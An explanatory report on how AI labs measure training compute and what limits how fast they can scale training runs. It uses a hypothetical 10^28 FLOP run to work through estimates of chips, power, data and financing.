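# How Fast AI Labs Can Scale Up Training Runs, and What Limits Them

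## What a training run is and how its size is measured

A training run is one continuous process, from start to finish, of adjusting an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to fit data. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Nearly all the work in a run is arithmetic, so researchers measure its size by the total number of operations, called its training compute. They state this total in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where a floating-point number is roughly a computer's version of a decimal.

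Training compute for notable models in a database from the research group Epoch AI has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so companies plan around them and the European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify models for extra scrutiny.

In this report's example run, a lab whose largest completed run used 10^27 FLOP wants to finish one of 10^28 FLOP, ten times as large, within six months. The lab needs chips, power, data, software that keeps working at the new scale, and some knowledge of how training behaves at that scale. Even if it has all of these, it might find that the model was not worth the expense.

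### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, works out which direction of change in each parameter would have improved the prediction, and adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction. The number of tokens processed between updates is called the batch size, and for large models it is in the millions. Pretraining repeats this update many thousands of times, each time on more text.

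Researchers score a model by its loss, which is its average error in predicting tokens. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the error on that token is −ln p. The error is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4. Loss falls smoothly enough as runs grow that researchers can fit formulas to it, called scaling laws, and use them to forecast the loss of a large run from a set of small ones.

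Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and a checking program or a second model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ considerably in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

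When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, which left little for RL. By 2025 the compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on RL and teaches models to work through problems at length, was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace can last only while the starting amount is small, but it led Epoch AI to expect that reasoning training could soon take up most of a frontier model's training compute.

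Epoch AI's totals add pretraining and the later stages with equal weight. They exclude the compute a lab uses to write training text with another model, have a small model imitate a large one, or train separate reward models to score attempts in RL. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing the synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch AI considers that an extreme case. The totals also exclude experiments that come before a run. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, for example, "training compute" means only the final run.

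### Two ways to count

Someone who knows the model and the data can count the operations directly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or 4 more FLOP, because the program has to trace the error back both to each parameter and to the signals passing between the model's layers. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, mainly for relating tokens to one another across a long text. It also suits pretraining better than RL, where much of the compute goes to generating the model's attempts.

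Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient check on this formula because Meta published both its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the figure Epoch AI gives in its list of large models.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

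A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if it never had to wait. In practice, it waits for data from its own memory, for results from other chips, and for engineers to fix failures. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Meta reported 38 to 43% for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, so 40% is a fair assumption for a large, well-managed run.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilization, as the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explain. When a lab discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI may estimate compute from the model's benchmark scores. The 90% interval around each estimate spans a factor of 3 either way if Epoch AI labels it confident, 10 if likely and 31 if speculative. A speculative estimate of 10^26 operations therefore has a 90% interval from about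 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

### Number formats and sparse models

Even exact FLOP counts can mislead, because training runs may use arithmetic of different precision. Large runs in recent years have mostly used 16-bit numbers for the bulk of their arithmetic, and some now use 8-bit numbers. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. A lab that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore double its FLOP on the same chips in the same number of days, but nobody would expect the model to be twice as good. Our World in Data notes that Epoch AI's figures are not adjusted for this.

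In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A sparse model, usually a mixture of experts, holds many blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. For a sparse model, the formula should count only the active parameters, those that a given token passes through. If a model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, using the total gives an answer eight times too large. Labs often publish neither the total nor the active parameter count.

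Chip manufacturers also use the term "sparsity" on their datasheets. They often quote a peak speed that assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros. Training rarely benefits from this, so estimates of training compute should use half the quoted speed.

### The example run in numbers

To complete 10^28 FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), the lab's chips must together average 1.16 × 10^21 operations per second. At 40% utilization, that requires a combined peak speed of 2.9 × 10^21. One of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, the generation on which OpenAI trained its largest model of 2026, peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 in dense 16-bit arithmetic (the datasheet's 5 × 10^15 is for sparse arithmetic). The lab therefore needs about 1.16 million of them. Its earlier run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed about 116,000 GPUs over the same hundred days. By comparison,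 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The chip count depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30% utilization, it rises to 1.5 million. If training filled the whole six months, it would drop to about 640,000, but then the chips would have to be running on the day the lab made its decision. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would in theory halve the count, to about 580,000, but the real saving would be smaller because some parts of the calculation need the extra precision.

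The usual starting point for sizing the model is the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that this ratio makes the best use of a run's compute, and it is named after the model they trained to demonstrate it. With N parameters and 20N tokens, the formula becomes 120N², and setting that equal to 10^28 gives about 9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens. Both grow with the square root of compute, so each is about 3.2 times what the lab would have used at 10^27.

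Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla ratio. Llama 3.1 405B had 38 tokens per parameter, and many smaller models have far more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to serve than a large one trained briefly. Sparse models also need more tokens per active parameter. At 60 tokens per active parameter, the example run would produce a model with 5.3 trillion active parameters, trained on about 320 trillion tokens. All these figures assume that the entire 10^28 FLOP goes to pretraining. If half went to RL, the dense model at the Chinchilla ratio would shrink to about 6.5 trillion parameters and 130 trillion tokens.

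### How large real runs have been

The estimates below all originate with Epoch AI. The first three come from its list of large models, and the Grok 4 figure comes from a summary of its main findings. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, the highest in the database, comes via Our World in Data.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Size of the example run by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
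| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 480 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 260 times |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 20 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 11 times |

So the lab in the example, like OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, has completed one training run of close to 10^27 FLOP.

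The hardware formula gives a rough check on the Astra estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the run at just over 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Running that many for 100 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would give 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, within 10% of the estimate. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the run length, utilization and number format are all assumptions, and Epoch AI may well have started from the same chip count. The count is more useful for setting an upper limit on the run's size. On the same assumptions, 100,000 such chips would need more than three years to perform 10^28 FLOP.

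At 4.3-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI estimates growth since 2020 at roughly fivefold a year, with a range of four to six, which shortens that to 17 months. Either trend gives little more than a doubling in six months, so the example lab would have to scale up about three times as fast as the historical pace.

The largest known training runs have recently grown more slowly than the long-run trend. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, and in the 19 months between its release and Astra's, the record only doubled. At the long-run rate, it would have grown tenfold. Some of the shortfall may be due to missing data, since about half of notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. But OpenAI's models also departed from their earlier growth pattern in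 the same period. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. Instead, it used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's models are smaller still. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The count includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread that cites a clarification on Twitter. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

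Nesov's guesses about the Opus 4 models show how an outside estimate can go wrong. He had put them at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter. He had also assumed 8-bit arithmetic, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit and he expected labs to design for that speedup. After Anthropic's statement, he moved to about 450 billion active parameters, 60 tokens per active parameter, and 16-bit arithmetic, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. His compute estimate fell fourfold, but his hardware estimate only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because each 16-bit operation takes twice as long as an 8-bit one. Both sets of assumptions were reasonable given what outsiders knew.

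Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores are probably consistently too high for a lab like Anthropic. The method infers a model's compute from what other models needed to reach the same scores, so a lab with better algorithms will seem to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for a similar reason: algorithms had improved since the release of the other models whose compute it had inferred from scores, so the estimate would probably have been too high. Even for models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

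If Kaplan's figure is right, the example run would be more than 100 times larger than the runs that trained most of the year's Claude models. A lab can evidently reach the frontier without one of the largest runs.

### What counts as quick, and as useful

"Quickly" will mean within a stated time from the decision to make the run, which is six months for the example lab. If training takes a hundred days, about 80 are left for finding chips and power, preparing data, testing the software, and running whatever checks the lab wants before it calls the model finished. A lab with a million chips already installed could conceivably meet that schedule. It would be much harder for a lab that still had to order them, even though the two runs would look identical in a database.

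"Usefully" means that the run does better than the other uses of the same compute. Instead of one run of 10^28 operations, the lab could do ten runs of the size it has already completed, a long programme of experiments, or far more RL on a model it already has. It could also sell the chips' time to customers. This test is stricter than requiring a model to beat its predecessor, because a better model can still be a poor use of a million chips.

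According to Epoch AI, OpenAI made GPT-5 with a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall to develop once experiments are included. An earlier pair of OpenAI models shows why reinforcement learning (RL) was attractive at the time. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% with GPT-4o to 77% with o1. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training that used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and judges that the same amount of further pretraining would have barely changed the score.

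## Four views on what limits the size of training runs

Outside observers disagree about why OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Some think the company had better uses for its chips, while others think it tried to train larger models and could not get them to work. People disagree in the same way about what stops any lab from making a much larger run, mostly citing money, the supply of chips and power, knowledge of how to train at a new scale, or the usefulness of the resulting model. Few people believe only one of these matters, but each leads to a different expectation for the example lab.

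### Money

Labs have a reason to keep paying for larger runs as long as the models keep improving. In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether it would be physically possible for training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Its researchers considered electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delays that build up as signals pass through a model and between chips. For each, they made a cautious estimate of the largest run it would allow. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 20 times the size of the example run, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. They expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

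If no physical limit prevents larger training runs, the main uncertainty is whether anyone will pay for them. Epoch AI estimated that the necessary investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether companies would make it. So far, the leading labs have kept raising their spending quickly. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, slightly slower than Anthropic's.

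A lab can also use chips it already has for a large run, temporarily moving them from serving customers or running experiments. Epoch AI thought a company might have as much as 80% of its AI capacity on training when a large run began. Labs may have more room to do this now than in 2024. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI pointed out that companies had kept building data centres while their training runs grew more slowly. The result is a compute overhang, a stock of chips much larger than past runs have used, which would allow a sudden jump in scale.

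On this view, the example lab can meet its deadline if it already has about a million recent chips, or can outbid other customers for chips that someone else has installed. It would have to give up several months of revenue and experiments, and if the run didn't happen, it would be because the lab decided the run wasn't worth that sacrifice. Epoch AI's forecast supports only part of this argument, because it covered what the industry could build by 2030, with three to five years' notice for new power stations, rather than what one lab could do in the next six months.

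### Supply

Others accept that the industry can build the chips and power stations but doubt that it can do so in time. A lab can rent enough chips for a small run within days. For larger runs, it has to buy chips, then build a data centre, then secure a power plant, and at the largest scales wait for new chip factories. Each step generally takes longer than the one before. Epoch AI made this argument in an essay after its 2024 forecast, and estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build something and having it ready for use.

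Investors could get around this by paying for several stages at once, but Epoch AI thinks they will not, because the sums are enormous and the returns are unknown. It expects them to fund one stage, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next. When a stage takes longer to build, investors learn about its returns later and so fund the next stage later. Growth can therefore slow well before investors run out of money or the industry reaches a physical limit.

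New chips also take a long time to arrive in quantity. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra NVL576 system for 2027, but Nesov expects companies to have installed only a fraction of the eventual total in 2028 and most of it in 2029. A lab that plans its run around the newest hardware may have to wait two years after the announced date to get enough of it.

If supply is the limit, the example lab will miss its deadline however much it offers to pay, unless it has nothing substantial left to build. It could succeed if it ordered the chips and buildings one to three years ago. It would then spend the six months mostly carrying out decisions it had already made.

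Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that labs could keep scaling their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if the total number of chips grew more slowly. Labs probably still have some room to do this, because the largest known run only doubled between early 2025 and the autumn of 2026, whereas fivefold growth each year would have used up most of that room by now. How much is left depends on how many chips the labs have promised to customers in the meantime.

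### Knowledge

A lab with a million working chips might still not know how to train a model on all of them. If each chip is equally reliable, a run on ten times as many chips has failures about ten times as often, and faults that were once too rare to notice become routine. Training can also go wrong because the gradients, the numbers used to calculate how to change each parameter, can grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing in a large model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that the main contribution of research on model design since 2019 may have been to make larger amounts of compute usable at all.

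Small tests take little compute, but they miss some of these problems and can mislead a lab about which methods to use. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that give little or no benefit in small runs, or even do harm, but become more valuable as compute grows. Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of hardware, but a lab designing a very large run has the same difficulty, because a method that looks useless in a small experiment could be the one it needs.

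If these points are right, labs have to learn partly by doing large runs, each of which takes months. More money pays for more experiments in parallel, but it does less to speed up a series of runs in which each depends on lessons from the previous one.

The OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5 gave some support to this view in a public discussion in April 2025. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the discussion, quotes a team member on the number and variety of failures they met. According to another set of notes, *GPT 4.5*, the team had first made several very large trial runs but still had to improve the system during the main run.

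A more recent argument draws on the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI published in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), thinks the explanation is fairly ordinary in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining and solved the problem around March 2026, with a model codenamed Spud. It then added two years' worth of other research and used its compute overhang to scale up in a few quick steps. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud as two years of research coming together.

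gw presents this as the explanation that others should have to beat, without insisting that it is true. It does fit the published curve. But loss also falls when a lab improves its data or its algorithms, so the curve cannot show how much larger the runs became. OpenAI measured the losses on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, and it admits that the sample is small. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz himself doubts.

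The example lab has only about 80 days for everything other than training, which leaves no time for a run of intermediate size. If knowledge is the limit, the lab might start the run on schedule and then lose weeks to failures, or finish with a model that falls short of its forecasts. It could still succeed, however. If gw is right, OpenAI moved very quickly once it had fixed its problems, and the lab could do the same if it has already learned most of what it needs from its 10^27 run. An outsider would find this hard to judge, because a lab close to solving such a problem can look just like one that is stuck.

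### Usefulness

Even a lab that could carry out a larger run might gain more by using the chips for something else. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the loss by less than the previous one did. RL, better data and better algorithms also have diminishing returns, but labs have developed some of them less fully, so the next dollar may bring more improvement there. A sensible lab would keep shifting compute to whichever use currently helps most, and would make the larger run only when that was the best use.

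Several people think other uses have recently had the advantage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference in scores to RL. Patel and Han conclude from small-scale experiments that better data has saved more pretraining compute than better model designs have. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent progress but still considers compute an important foundation.

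A very large model also tends to be expensive to serve. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan could use it at first, because OpenAI lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone else. Labs can also benefit from waiting. If algorithms keep improving, a lab can reach the same level of ability with less compute next year, while a lab in the middle of a long run can't easily adopt new methods. For this reason, Epoch AI doubted that labs would let training runs last more than a year.

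On this view, the example lab could probably make its run, but doing so would be unwise. If that is true of labs generally, some will own a million suitable chips and still not attempt a run of 10^28 FLOP. A guess by Nesov, a commenter in the thread that backslashN started, fits this expectation. He put Anthropic's next larger pretraining run at about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a seventh of the example run. Before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used, he had expected a considerably larger run.

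The balance could shift back towards size. *Fortune* described GPT-4.5 as the last model that OpenAI would build with its old pretraining method, but Mowshowitz finds that the company's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. One possible reason is that RL depends on what the model has already learned. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* cites evidence from open-source projects that RL works much better on models with more pretraining. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that the original reason for scaling models up was that they "weren't smart enough" for RL from human feedback. If so, a lab that invests heavily in RL will at some point gain more by applying it to a larger model than by doing more RL on the same one.

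### How far the views are compatible

The same lab could run into all four limits in turn. It might struggle to raise the money, wait two years for a data centre, lose several months to failures after it opened, and by then have found a cheaper way to get the model it wanted. For a new company without chips, supply is the most pressing problem. Google or OpenAI, which already have huge numbers of chips, would have more reason to worry about reliability and other uses for those chips.

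Epoch AI has argued for both the money view and the supply view, and the two arguments are compatible. Its 2024 forecast estimated what companies could build by 2030 if they were willing to pay. Its later essay considered how quickly they would actually commit the money, given how long they would have to wait for results. But the two suggest different futures. A reader of the forecast alone might expect growth to continue until investors lost interest, whereas the essay gives a reason for growth to slow even while investors remain keen. Epoch AI also makes a small version of the knowledge argument in a footnote, saying that a lab has reason to grow in stages because it needs to see how an algorithm behaves with more compute before it risks a much larger run.

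The knowledge and usefulness views are harder to reconcile as explanations of what OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training (RL and the other stages after pretraining). GPT-4.5 was an exception because of its size. According to gw, pretraining loss stayed flat because attempts to scale up failed. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 attributes that model's smaller training run to a decision to prioritize post-training.

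GPT-4.5 reached about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had some ability to train large models. It may have tried to scale up further and failed, or it may have decided not to try. Both may also have happened, since a company whose large runs keep failing has good reason to turn to RL, and success with RL makes fixing those runs less urgent. Records of the runs that OpenAI started and abandoned would help to distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI has not published them.

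A lab might also hold back on purpose, for safety, which none of these views covers. Kaplan describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for labs to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would not go past each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has put off its next large pretraining run until January 2027, which appears to be a voluntary step of this kind. So if a lab trains a smaller model than its chips would allow, that doesn't necessarily mean a larger one was impossible or not worth the money.

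### Where the views part

**Hardware.** The money and supply views differ on whether the example lab can get a million suitable chips, with power, in time to start training. Much depends on how many chips it can take from other work. A company may own more than a million, but they may be spread over several sites and chip generations, with many reserved for customers under contract.

**Time.** In the hardware formula, doubling the number of chips halves the time a run takes. This holds only while the chips can divide the calculation efficiently. Past that point, a lab behind schedule can't catch up by buying more chips. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that this limit was far above 10^28 FLOP, but that was for runs of up to nine months, and the example lab has about a hundred days.

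**Reliability.** Everyone expects more failures with more chips. The software must detect each fault, replace the chip and resume training quickly enough that the interruptions delay the run by only a few days in total. If it can't, the lab could have enough chips and still miss the deadline.

**Data.** On the money view, there should be enough training data for growth to continue until 2030. On the usefulness view, better data is one of the main alternatives to a larger run. A shortage of good text would be a problem for both views. Patel and Han suggest that large models may gain less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. But they warn that there is a limit to how much a lab can filter a fixed collection.

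**Skipped steps.** The example lab wants to go straight from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It loses little by skipping the steps in between if smaller experiments can reveal most of what will happen at the new scale. Otherwise, it may first need a run of perhaps 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would use up most of the six months. Even in gw's account of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026, the company scaled up in several steps.

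**Worth.** A lab with enough chips, data and reliable software would still have to decide whether a large run is worth doing. It can try more RL on its existing model for a few weeks and stop if the results are poor. A large run commits most of its chips for months based on a forecast of loss, which is only loosely related to what customers will pay for.

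## Whether a lab can get enough chips and power in time

A lab can get the chips for a larger training run by buying or renting new ones and finding somewhere to run them, or by reassigning chips it already uses to serve customers and run experiments. Adding chips is slow but can continue for as long as someone pays for it, while reassigning them is much faster but soon uses up the chips available.

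Analysts usually count a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. The example run needs a combined peak speed of 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second, or about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, for a hundred days. Its power needs can be estimated from Colossus 2, which xAI built in Memphis. Epoch AI expected the site to hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity for its computing hardware at about 946 megawatts (MW). At that ratio, the example run's chips need about 2.5 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40%, for a total of 3 to 3.5 GW, about four times the average electricity use of San Diego.

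### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI compared the power a very large run would need with the power one company could get. Its baseline was Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself and up to 1,700 with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so Meta's run needed about 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Meta's, or about 6 GW.

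Epoch AI estimated the capacity of all US data centres at about 40 GW and assumed it would grow 15% a year, to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have 8 GW, more than the 6 GW the run would need. Epoch AI's range for a single run was 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, but most of that range assumed that a company could train one model across several sites. It thought a single campus might have 1 to 5 GW.

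Chip supply looked less restrictive than power. Epoch AI estimated that one training run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP, after dividing the expected supply among several labs and setting some aside for serving customers. The estimate ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents.

By the same arithmetic, a 1 GW campus could manage 10^28 FLOP in 2030, with a third of the power that the example lab needs in 2026. Epoch AI assumed better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and a run of up to nine months. The example lab needs so much power mainly because its schedule is tight.

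### How the forecast looks in 2026

Power for AI data centres has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. North American AI data centres had about 3 GW at the end of 2023 and would have had to grow 47% a year to reach 30 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* now estimates that US sites will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, which implies growth of 60 to 80% a year. Part of that growth is still a projection, but it would bring the US close to 30 GW about three years early.

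Single campuses have also reached the bottom of their forecast range. In November 2026, the largest operating site that Epoch AI tracked was Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had 1,037 MW for computing hardware. The largest site in Epoch AI's projections is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which it expects to have 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and says about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

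The supply of chips is roughly on course to give one lab the 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for a single training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* gives a total of 17.1 million. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. If the total stock grew at that rate from 20 million, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the same share of 780 million would be 80 to 120 million.

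Four more years of such growth would be very expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It thinks the leading labs can keep increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of all chips. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require the whole industry to more than double its spending annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

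The 2024 forecast has held up well on what the industry can build, but training runs have not kept pace. The compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, much faster than it has grown since early 2025.

### Why larger projects take longer

None of this helps a lab that wants its chips in six months. Epoch AI estimated how long a company has to wait at each level of spending in a later essay on lead times.

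| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

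The wait rises from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, or about one year for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI applied this rule to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Because the delays accumulate, including them moves the date to about 2035.

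The rule is rough, since it rests on a handful of projects at each level. In the essay's closing discussion, Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold increase and accepts that four is plausible. It also acknowledges that political will or better planning could shorten the waits, and some have since become shorter. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, but its November 2026 ranking gives a completion date of 2028.

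There is less support for the assumption that investors will wait for results before paying for the next stage. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion in loans that were then made for it. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with a combined 1.43 GW. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders supplied the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

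The lenders committed all the chip money before seeing what the first chips earned. They release it in about 16 stages, each after equipment is delivered. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. OpenAI's spending also suggests this. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, whereas the essay had assumed 2.2-fold growth.

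Construction takes time even when a lab has the money. The Anthropic deals work out to about $45 billion per GW for chips and buildings together, so a lab that built the example run's capacity from scratch would spend over $100 billion. In Epoch AI's table, that amount falls between upgrading a chip factory and building a new one, with a wait of at least two years.

### How long real sites have taken

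xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. That is the usual example of what a determined company can do, and it would fit within the example lab's six months. But it supplied only about a thirtieth of the computing power that the example run needs.

Colossus 2 is the fastest of the much larger sites. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI projected it would reach 1 GW in 12 months, faster than any of the other four gigawatt sites expected that year. Epoch AI's data for the site start in February 2025, when no chips were running. The site had about 280,000 H100-equivalents by October and twice as many by April 2026. The full 1.1 million were due that July, about 17 months after February 2025. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, where construction began in 2024, was due to reach a million H100-equivalents in November 2026.

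By November, each of the three largest sites had probably passed 1 GW of total power, if we add cooling and other overheads to Epoch AI's computing hardware figures at its default rates. Only New Carlisle had passed 1 GW on computing hardware alone.

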